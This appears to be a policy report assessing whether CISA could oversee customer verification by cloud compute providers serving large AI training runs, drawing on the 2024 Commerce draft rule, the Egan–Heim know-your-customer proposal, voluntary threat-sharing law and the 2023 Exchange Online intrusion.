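# CISA as an Overseer of Cloud Compute Customers: Its Powers, Habits and Capacity

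## The job of overseeing cloud compute customers, and the agency considered for it

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defense agency of the United States. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It protects the networks of federal civilian agencies and advises the companies that run power grids, water systems, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, mostly on a voluntary basis. Compute providers, chiefly cloud companies and data-center operators, rent out computing power over the internet. Since 2021, US officials and researchers have drawn up plans to make these providers identify their customers and report some of them to the government. The Commerce Department has been responsible for this work so far. CISA is a possible alternative or partner because the plans began as a measure against hackers and CISA already deals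 with the large cloud companies.

### How AI developers rent computing power

Training a large AI model means running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that most developers cannot practically build and maintain data centers for this. They instead rent from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

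A small customer can often open a cloud account with little more than an email address and a means of payment. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to ask in advance, because the chips are scarce, and usually negotiates with a sales team over a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so their own invoices tell them how much computation a customer has bought. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second, they complete 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, at full speed. (Real training runs go slower than that.)

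Providers have a much harder time knowing what a customer does with the chips. They promise confidentiality in their contracts, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. A provider may not even be able to tell whether a customer is training a new model or running a finished one for its users.

### The case for customer verification in 2023

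Customer verification means establishing who a customer is, and who is behind it, before or while serving it. Banks call it know-your-customer, or KYC. Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, took the idea from banking and applied it to compute.

Egan and Heim started from a gap in export law. The Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely, and no rule required American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. A bill then before the House would have banned such remote use. Egan and Heim opposed a ban, which they thought would reduce American providers' market share while China built or found computing power elsewhere. They also argued that a rental is easier to police than a sale, because a provider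 can measure a customer's use and shut it off at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

Their other argument was about domestic safety. The most capable models tend to need the most computation, so a government that knew who the largest compute customers were would know which developers to watch, including American ones.

Under their scheme, the duty would begin at a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. The checks would cover a company's registration, its directors, and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. Providers would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written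 by the government. That profile could include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need.

Egan and Heim acknowledged several difficulties. A customer could split one large project among several accounts or providers, or hide behind a shell company. Providers that shared information to catch this might face antitrust problems. Egan and Heim offered practical answers to some of these problems, such as spot checks by a government enforcement team. For others, including how to verify a customer's stated purpose without prying into its data, they mainly called for more research.

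They also cite banking as a warning. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was poor. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. The Treasury office that now enforces these duties, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), had $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, with funding for 350 staff. It covers far more firms than a compute scheme would, so its budget is at best an upper limit on what such a scheme would need.

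Parts of the paper have dated. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to catch only a handful of models, but they noted that the computing power required for training was doubling every six to twelve months. After three years at that pace, the largest training runs would use 8 to 64 times as much computing power as a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the threshold reviewed regularly. They also did not address the computing power that developers use to run models after training.

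### What the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024

By then the government was working on its own scheme. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records through the courts. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI also instructed the Secretary to make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with hacking.

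Commerce combined both in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The draft is the most detailed official description of the overseer's job.

The rule would apply to US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning processing, storage, networks and similar resources on which customers run software they choose. This broad definition includes free trials and US firms that resell someone else's capacity, but excludes the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud services.

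Each provider would need a written customer identification program. It would have to find out whether a prospective customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, and if they were, the remaining duties would fall away. For a foreign customer the provider would record:

- name and address, including the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
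- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times
- the names of beneficial owners, defined as anyone with substantial control or at least a 25% stake.

The provider would then verify the foreign customer's identity, through documents or other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Commerce decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought doing so would be unduly burdensome. Egan and Heim had wanted them, though only for the few customers above their threshold.

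Most of this information would stay with the provider. Commerce would receive an annual certification that describes the program and includes the number of foreign accounts still unverified. It could also require the provider to submit a copy of the program within ten calendar days.

Separate rules would cover AI training runs. A provider would have to report to Commerce any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model able to help with hacking, for example by finding software flaws or automating parts of an attack. The report would be due within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices; Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, along with conditions on the size and wiring of the chip cluster. The report would identify the customer and give the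 estimated number of operations, start and end dates, type of chip, and how the customer protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also disclose any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. Foreign resellers would report through their US supplier.

The Commerce draft would check every foreign account, however small, but no American ones, so an American company training the most powerful model in the world would trigger no report. Egan and Heim's proposal would check only the largest customers, of any nationality. They had also suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold.

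Industry objected to much of it. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. Providers would then avoid a hard judgment, but the government would have to catch false certifications. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF supported the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective. Some companies had made a similar objection to Commerce in 2021, saying that capable hackers know how to get around an identity check. This objection applies more to the small accounts that hackers use than to a contract for thousands of chips, where the provider has weeks of negotiation in which to look at the buyer.

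### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which are based on an order Trump issued in 2021.

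Commerce has meanwhile closed part of the gap with an export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

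The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 such chips, whether in one data center or several linked ones. Because the threshold measures capacity rather than the size of a training run, it also covers running models. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, and Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

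This is customer verification of a kind, and it is already binding. But Commerce aimed it at overseas data centers and a particular set of countries. It does not require American providers to identify all their foreign customers, or to report individual training runs. Nor did Commerce write it alone. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, the bureau credits the drafting and direction to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

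### What an overseer would have to do

The 2024 draft is still the best guide to the work. An agency that took it on would have to do six things.

1. Write a binding rule. The agency needs legal power over private companies, and it has to take a draft through public comment to a final text. Commerce relied on the president's emergency economic powers, and three years after the 2021 order it had reached the proposal stage. The overseer would also have to keep updating the technical test for a reportable model.

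2. Receive and protect customer data. Training reports would bring the government names, payment details and internet addresses, along with descriptions of how developers guard their model weights. Foreign intelligence services would want to steal such a collection.

3. Judge which customers matter. Somebody has to set the threshold, see through shell companies, and decide which training runs deserve a follow-up question. That takes knowledge of AI development and of corporate ownership, and probably access to intelligence.

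4. Check compliance. Under the draft, Commerce would review annual certifications, assess the riskier providers, and ask for audits. Egan and Heim expected this to be difficult, since the providers would understand the technology better than their regulator.

5. Punish breaches. The draft provides for civil penalties of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. Willful violators could face fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

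6. Act quickly. Providers would have 15 days to report a training run and another 15 to answer follow-up questions. Commerce could also order providers to refuse particular foreign customers, or customers from particular countries, but no provider would have to comply until 180 days after the decision. The 116-day run in the earlier example could start and finish within that time.

### CISA's origin and structure

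Congress created CISA through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018, which Trump signed on November 16 of that year. The act turned an existing part of DHS, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, into an operating agency with its own director. The directorate dated from 2007. Besides working on cybersecurity, it guarded federal buildings and ran the department's biometric identity database, which matches fingerprints and faces. The building guards stayed until 2019, but the act moved the biometric office elsewhere in DHS, so CISA started without its predecessor's main identity-checking operation.

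The act gave the agency three divisions. The Cybersecurity Division defends federal civilian networks and warns companies about threats and software flaws. The Infrastructure Security Division deals with bombings and other physical dangers to critical sites. The Emergency Communications Division helps police, fire and medical services stay in contact during a disaster. By the early 2020s CISA also had a center for analyzing risks that cross industries, a division for its regional staff and another for relations with industry. It has lost many employees since January 2025. CISA's overall mission is to reduce risk to the country's digital and physical infrastructure, but none of these units has the general task of finding out who a private company's customers are.

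CISA is a candidate mainly because the 2021 order treats rented servers as a tool for hacking, which is CISA's main subject. The agency also has working contacts with the big cloud companies, and Congress has told it to set up mandatory reporting of cyber incidents, which would give it practice in receiving sensitive reports from businesses. But CISA usually asks whether a system is secure, while an overseer of compute customers would more often have to ask who owns the company renting the chips and why it wants so many. FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security are closer to that kind of work.

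Neither of the two detailed plans names CISA as the lead agency for customer verification. In its 2024 draft, Commerce kept the job in its own office for technology supply chains, which the Bureau of Industry and Security took over in 2022. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in Commerce, drawing on the bureau, FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and did not mention CISA. The main AI bills before Congress in 2026 would also put their regulator in Commerce. The case for CISA rests on its mission and contacts rather than on a published plan, though a less prominent proposal may give it the lead. Under the 2024 draft, Commerce would consult the Secretary of Homeland Security, who heads CISA's parent department, among others, before exempting a provider or shutting out a foreign customer.

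## How CISA works with companies that need not cooperate

CISA's contacts with industry are a large part of the case for giving it this job, and nearly all of them are voluntary. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report cyber incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A rule that would require many other organizations to report is still under White House review. Until it takes effect, a hospital, bank or compute provider that suffers a break-in can decide whether to tell CISA, though it may have duties to other authorities.

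### How a warning travels

Suppose a hospital chain finds that an intruder has entered its network from a server rented under a false name. The hospital's security staff record the server's internet address, save the malicious file the intruder left behind, and work out how the intruder got in. Security specialists call such clues indicators, because another organization that finds the same address or file in its own records was probably targeted by the same attacker.

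The hospital can pass the clues on in several ways. The most mechanical is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a CISA service that moves indicators between computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, a participant signs an agreement, sets up a dedicated server and connects it to its security equipment. CISA's server then pushes new indicators to every participant in real time, so another hospital's equipment can block the address before its staff have heard of the attack.

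The hospital could also give the clues to an industry group that collects them for its sector and forwards them to the government. Or it could fill in CISA's online incident form. CISA expanded the form in November 2026 and now uses it to ask whether an incident involved malware, hacking techniques, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or an insider. CISA compares the answers with other reports, looks for a common campaign, and warns likely targets.

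The other hospitals gain the most, since they get a warning before they are hit. CISA learns of attacks on networks it does not run. "One organization's detection is another's protection," said Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity work, when the new form came out.

The hospital that reported the attack gains less, because it already knows about it. It may get some technical help, and it can hope that others will warn it next time. But it immediately risks lawsuits from patients, questions from a regulator about why its network was so easy to enter, and competitors hearing about the attack.

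### The legal protections

Congress tried to reduce those risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", but it is three years older than the agency and also covers sharing between companies in which the agency has no part.) The law gives a company that shares indicators or defensive measures several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing in the way the law allows.
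- Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- Journalists and other members of the public cannot obtain the material through public-records requests.
- Handing material to the government does not waive legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.
- Regulators face limits on using the indicators in enforcement against the companies that shared them.

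In return, the company has to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. This requirement seems to have worked. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law.

The older Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program comes from a 2002 law, has no expiry date, and covers a wider range of material, such as a description of a plant's weak points. A company submits the information with a request for protection. If CISA accepts it, the material is exempt from public-records laws. If the company also submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Companies that fill in CISA's incident form can ask for this protection too.

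Neither set of protections fits customer verification well. The 2002 law covers only information that a company submits voluntarily, so it would not cover reports that compute providers had to file. Congress, or the agency writing the rule, would have to provide for confidentiality separately.

The 2015 law has a different limit, since it covers only information about threats. A customer's identity counts only if it helps describe a threat. A provider that catches a customer attacking a hospital can share the details. But if a foreign company rents 10,000 chips through a shell company and trains a model, it has not attacked anybody and leaves no malicious file for AIS to pass on. Its name and payment details are the kind of information the law generally requires companies to remove before sharing.

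### Where the chain breaks

The first problem is that victims may not report attacks. The FBI spent about seven months inside the systems of Hive, a ransomware group, before shutting it down in January 2023, and could see whom Hive had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of the victims had gone to law enforcement. That figure doesn't cover reports to CISA, which companies may find less intimidating than the police, but Hive is one of the few cases in which investigators could compare reports with a list of actual victims.

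Companies that join AIS often receive threat indicators without sharing any. Most of the indicators in the system come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, though some of those agencies got them from companies they regulate.

In September 2024, the DHS inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through AIS had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One large contributor had stopped sending data because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping others. The volume later recovered, but in September 2025 the inspector general found that AIS relied on a small number of contributors and that CISA had not decided what would happen to the service if the 2015 law expired.

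These numbers are a poor measure of candor, because a stale web address counts as much as the first trace of a foreign spy service, and the total can change a lot when one contributor leaves. But they show that a voluntary channel can lose nine-tenths of its traffic in two years without anybody breaking a rule. An agency that needs a complete list of large foreign compute customers could not tolerate such a loss, though companies defending their networks can, because they have other sources of warnings.

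In September 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, called for the national cybersecurity strategy to include ways of measuring whether threat sharing works. In March 2024 GAO reported on CISA's help with industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and power plants. Of 13 outside organizations it consulted, 12 gave examples of good experiences. Seven also described problems, including a shortage of CISA staff with the right skills. CISA had four employees and five contractors to investigate attacks on such systems.

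The last problem is with what CISA sends back to companies. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the previous year, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company that reports and hears nothing back has less reason to report again.

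### The councils and the cyber defense collaborative

Some information is too sensitive or too vague to report on a form. For example, a company might suspect that its whole industry depends on one weak supplier and want to discuss this before putting anything in writing. The government has bodies for such discussions.

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and information technology. In most sectors, companies and trade groups run a sector coordinating council, and the relevant federal, state and local agencies sit on a matching government council. A sector risk management agency leads the government's side. CISA has that role for several sectors, including information technology, which covers most cloud companies.

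A 1972 law generally requires open meetings, public records and a balanced membership when a federal agency sets up a group of outsiders to advise it. Companies will not describe their weaknesses in meetings that reporters can attend, so in 2006 DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legal framework that exempted joint meetings of the industry and government councils from those requirements.

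DHS ended the framework in March 2025. The companies kept their own councils but lost the legal cover under which they had met with the government. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still setting up the replacement, called ANCHOR, in September 2026, a year and a half later.

CISA started a more selective group, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in August 2021. Its first members included large cloud, telecommunications and security companies, together with agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. While the councils mostly discuss policy and long-term risks, the collaborative deals with current attacks and prepares joint plans for future ones. In December 2021 its members shared information about Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a small piece of software used in thousands of other programs. Companies report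 what they see on their customers' networks, and CISA can combine it with what the government knows.

An overseer of compute customers could usefully ask these bodies whether a reporting threshold made technical sense, or what a shell company's order tends to look like. They would be poorly suited to checking compliance, because the companies decide what to share and CISA cannot penalize a member for leaving something out.

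CISA's position at the center of this network has also become less secure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA had no visible part in the government's newest AI security project in October 2026.

### A law on short renewals

Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year term. Since that term ended, the law has lapsed twice, and Congress has extended it through temporary provisions in spending bills.

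| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law expires for the first time |
| November 12, 2025 | A spending bill restores it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expires again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moves the expiry to December 11, 2026 |

The first gap lasted about six weeks, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) shows. The second lasted a few days. The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to a law firm's note, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had kept sharing during the gaps therefore regained their protection, though they could not have known at the time that they would.

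The cyber information-sharing law now expires on December 11, 2026, under the stopgap bill described in Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). A draft spending bill of December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would keep the government funded until March 19, 2027. Congress has used such bills to extend the law before, but it had not passed this one when the draft appeared.

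Few people in Congress oppose the law. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it through 2035, and Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the matching Senate committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date. The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, who wants the renewal to include an amendment against government pressure on social media companies. He objects to CISA's dealings with platforms during the Biden years over false claims about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech. Peters says Paul is confusing the law with the agency.

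Business groups are still pressing Congress to renew the information sharing law. On November 1, 2026, 35 of them asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). They argued that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have less time to warn each other. The renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate version. Trump's cyber officials also want a straightforward extension.

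The stalemate matters for customer verification because a law giving CISA power over compute providers would probably have to pass the same Senate committee. Its chairman, Paul, has held up a voluntary program that industry, the White House and both parties support, and a compulsory one would give him more to object to. But he may move to another committee in 2027, and he would also lose the chairmanship if the Senate majority changed.

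On December 7, 2026, four days before the law's expiry date, the White House sent agencies a memo telling them to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cyber incidents and find ways to encourage voluntary sharing, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Agencies have 12 months to do this, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Officials want companies to report incidents that no law requires them to disclose. In return, regulators would offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to use information volunteered in good faith against the company that gave it. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

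The memo is also meant as a stopgap in case Congress does not renew the law, according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). The memo can replace only part of the law. A regulator can decide not to use a company's report in its own enforcement, but only a statute can stop customers from suing or create exemptions from antitrust and public-records law.

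### Would the power to punish end the candor?

Many people who work on these partnerships believe companies speak openly to CISA because it cannot punish them. An engineer who finds a flaw can call CISA the same day. If CISA could fine the company, the engineer would first have to ask the lawyers, who would cut the message down to what the law required. CISA would get its compulsory reports but lose the early, uncertain and embarrassing information that is most useful during an attack.

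Aviation offers some support for this view. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration asked American pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting mistakes to the agency that licenses them and can suspend them, so it handed the program to NASA, which has no power over pilots and has run it since 1976. The December memo also assumes that fear of regulators keeps companies quiet, since otherwise a safe harbor would achieve little.

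The lapses of the 2015 law provide a rough test of how much legal fear matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without the law companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". Some companies may have stopped sharing. Cybersecurity Dive observed after the first lapse that businesses that had stopped might not resume for a two-month extension. But Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers from starting, or from sharing more.

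His alliance exists to share information, so its members would probably be the last companies to stop. The lapses also exposed companies to lawsuits and public-records requests, but did not give CISA new powers to fine them. Still, established partners seem more likely to keep sharing than the warnings suggested, while companies that were already hesitant seem more sensitive to legal risk.

The electricity industry provides a closer comparison. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces compulsory cybersecurity standards on power companies and can fine them. It also runs the industry's center for sharing threat information, which power companies use. NERC keeps the center's staff and data apart from its enforcement staff. The case suggests that one organization can do both jobs if companies trust that the two are kept separate. However, NERC had to make that separation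 formal, and it built its center for one industry whose members it knows well.

Critics of the voluntary model argue that it misses the companies the government most needs to hear from, because careless companies have more to hide than those with good security and are less likely to report. The Hive figures fit this argument, although they do not show which victims stayed silent or why. Congress came to a similar view in 2022, when it ordered CISA to write the rule on compulsory incident reports. The Congressional Research Service calls this a substantive change, since the government had decided that it could not get a complete picture from voluntary reports.

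It also points out that voluntary sharing runs continually and in all directions, and can stop an attack before it happens, while compulsory reports go only from the company to the government, after an incident. On this evidence, voluntary sharing gives CISA detailed information, as its defenders say, but leaves gaps in coverage, as its critics say.

### Customers who want to stay unidentified

Customer verification depends on wide coverage, because a customer who wants to hide needs to find only one provider that does not ask. If the ten largest cloud companies volunteered to check their customers, the customer with the most to conceal would go to a smaller one or to a reseller. The checks would still have some value, since that customer might have to pay more or accept older chips, but CISA would learn about other customers and miss the one it was looking for.

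The provider's interests are different too. The hospital wants the intruder gone, but a compute provider that reports a customer is giving up income. Large providers do have reasons to investigate, including sanctions law and their reputation. A small one with idle chips has a strong reason to accept a weak explanation. And a provider that never asked who its customer was can't tell CISA, however candid it is. In the hospital's case, CISA would know the attacking server's address and the provider would know the false name used to rent it, but neither would know who the renter was.

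Congress could require cloud companies to share more threat information, an option the Congressional Research Service lists along with duties on cybersecurity firms and critical infrastructure companies. This would bring in more reports of attacks, but it would not by itself make a provider find out who owns a customer that has attacked nobody.

So the identity checks would have to be compulsory, whichever agency oversees them. If CISA were that agency, compute providers might be less candid with it, because some of what they now tell it is closely tied to what an overseer would want to know. Under the 2024 Commerce draft, for example, a report on a training run would disclose recent breaches that had exposed the customer's model weights. If a provider's weak security had contributed to such a breach, the provider might today describe the problem to CISA in confidence. It would be less likely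 to do so if CISA could also open a penalty case over the provider's reports.

CISA could try NERC's solution and put the identity reports in a separate office, with staff who have no access to what companies share voluntarily. That would protect some of the companies' candor, but it would also lose part of the benefit of choosing CISA, because the staff judging a suspicious customer could not freely use the threat information that providers had shared with their colleagues.

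## What CISA does with cloud and AI companies today

CISA deals with the large cloud companies mainly on the security of their systems. It leads the government's work with their sector, has campaigned for safer products, and since June 2026 has had several tasks under a presidential order on AI. CISA has learned a lot from this work about how providers keep intruders out, but very little about who rents their servers.

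### The sector role for information technology

CISA is the sector risk management agency for eight critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. That sector includes most compute providers, along with software and hardware makers and the operators of the internet's address system. Under a defense law that took effect in January 2021, sector risk management agencies have a duty to assess the risks to their sectors, coordinate with companies in them, share information about threats, help during incidents and contribute to emergency plans.

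For this purpose CISA can ask a cloud company almost anything, such as which hospitals and banks depend on a particular data center or how the company vets its suppliers. The company can decline to answer, because the 2021 law gives a sector agency no power to demand information or impose penalties.

Some sector agencies do have such powers, but they get them from other laws. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, helps lead the transportation sector, which includes pipelines. After a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, in May 2021, TSA ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents and later to adopt specific protections. It could do this because Congress had separately allowed it to issue binding security directives. CISA leads the sector that includes cloud companies but has no comparable power to regulate them.

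In the sector's planning documents, government and industry planners divided its work into six critical functions, one of which is "identity management". They meant the certificates, logins and digital signatures that computers use to recognize authorized users. These don't establish who a customer really is, because a customer can have a secure login under an invented name.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

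CISA's dealings with Microsoft between 2023 and 2025 are the best-documented case of what it can get from a cloud company by persuasion.

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

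The hackers got in by forging tokens, not by guessing passwords. A token is a small piece of data that a cloud service issues when a user logs in, and it keeps the user logged in. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that its servers can recognize them. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to make their own tokens. Microsoft had intended the key only for personal accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key work on the mail servers of companies and government agencies too. Microsoft should also have retired the key long before, but it had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after a replacement caused an outage.

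The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June and told Microsoft. The department could detect it because its premium license included a log entry each time somebody opened a message, and its security staff had written a rule that searched these entries for unusual access. Customers with cheaper licenses did not have the entries and could not have found the hackers this way.

CISA had already been pressing Microsoft to stop charging extra for such logs. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023. On July 19 it announced that it would add more than 30 types of log data to its standard service at no extra charge, and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said CISA and Microsoft had been working on this for over a year. Federal agencies had the additional logs by February 2024, and CISA later published a guide to using them.

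Persuasion succeeded in this case, giving customers around the world better records without CISA having to write a rule or go to court. But a year of talks had produced no announcement until a week after a very public embarrassment, when members of Congress were demanding answers. The government was also one of Microsoft's largest customers, which gave CISA more influence than it would have over a company that sells mainly to private AI developers. CISA could not count on having both a scandal and a large government account behind it with every compute provider.

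### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In August 2023, DHS asked the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate. President Biden had ordered the board's creation in 2021, modeling it on the one that investigates plane crashes. Its members came from government agencies and private companies, and CISA staffed and funded it. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

Microsoft cooperated, but the board still concluded in its April 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The board made 25 recommendations to cloud companies and the government, on subjects such as default logging, login standards and notifying victims.

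The board had no legal force behind its inquiry, but it pressed Microsoft into correcting a public statement. In September 2023 Microsoft had said publicly that the hackers probably obtained the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft told the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly about its plans. The board could not establish how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft didn't know either.

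The report had some effect. In May 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. In January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term, DHS ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the board. This stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. The executive branch can abolish a body that exists only by executive decision, which would be a weakness in any office meant to watch compute customers for years.

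Customer verification would not have prevented the intrusion, since the hackers impersonated existing customers instead of signing up as new ones. It might have helped afterwards, because the hackers needed servers to send their forged tokens, and somebody had rented or otherwise obtained them. Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers was a response to that problem. The board concentrated on the stolen key and how Microsoft had protected it, as one would expect from a group of security experts.

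### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA tried to extend this approach from one company to the whole industry. In its Secure by Design campaign, which began in 2023, it argued that software makers should build security into their products so that customers do not have to add it. In May 2024 CISA invited companies to sign a pledge. The first 68 signers included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and more than 250 companies had signed by early 2025.

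The signers promised to work toward seven goals within a year:

- more use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code or a physical key, besides a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of whole types, such as those that let an attacker slip commands into a database
- faster installation of security updates by customers
- a public policy for outsiders who report flaws
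- prompt and complete public records of flaws
- better logs for customers who need to investigate an intrusion.

The pledge's last goal applied the lesson of Exchange Online to the other companies that signed. The pledge covered business software and cloud services but was not legally binding.

Each company chose its own way to measure progress and published its own results, so nobody can rank the companies or calculate what the pledge achieved overall. Amazon reported that more than 750,000 of the most powerful user accounts in its cloud had turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. Google and Microsoft also moved toward requiring it for their cloud customers. These changes are useful, but Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, that it would start requiring multi-factor authentication for some of these accounts, and would presumably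 have done so without the pledge. The two CISA officials who led the campaign left the agency in April 2025.

The pledge also illustrates the difference between account security and customer verification. A second login factor makes it likely that the person logging in is the one who opened the account, but it does not establish that person's legal name or employer. A shell company could log in with a physical security key without revealing who controls it.

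### CISA and AI before June 2026

CISA treated AI in much the same way, as something attackers and defenders use and companies have to secure. In August 2024 it appointed its first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein. She had helped write the agency's AI plan and organize the first exercise in which government and companies rehearsed an AI-related incident, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). She had also led a trial of AI tools that search for software flaws.

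In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a center where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI systems. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity work, told reporters that the project was still an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). He did not know when it would be finished.

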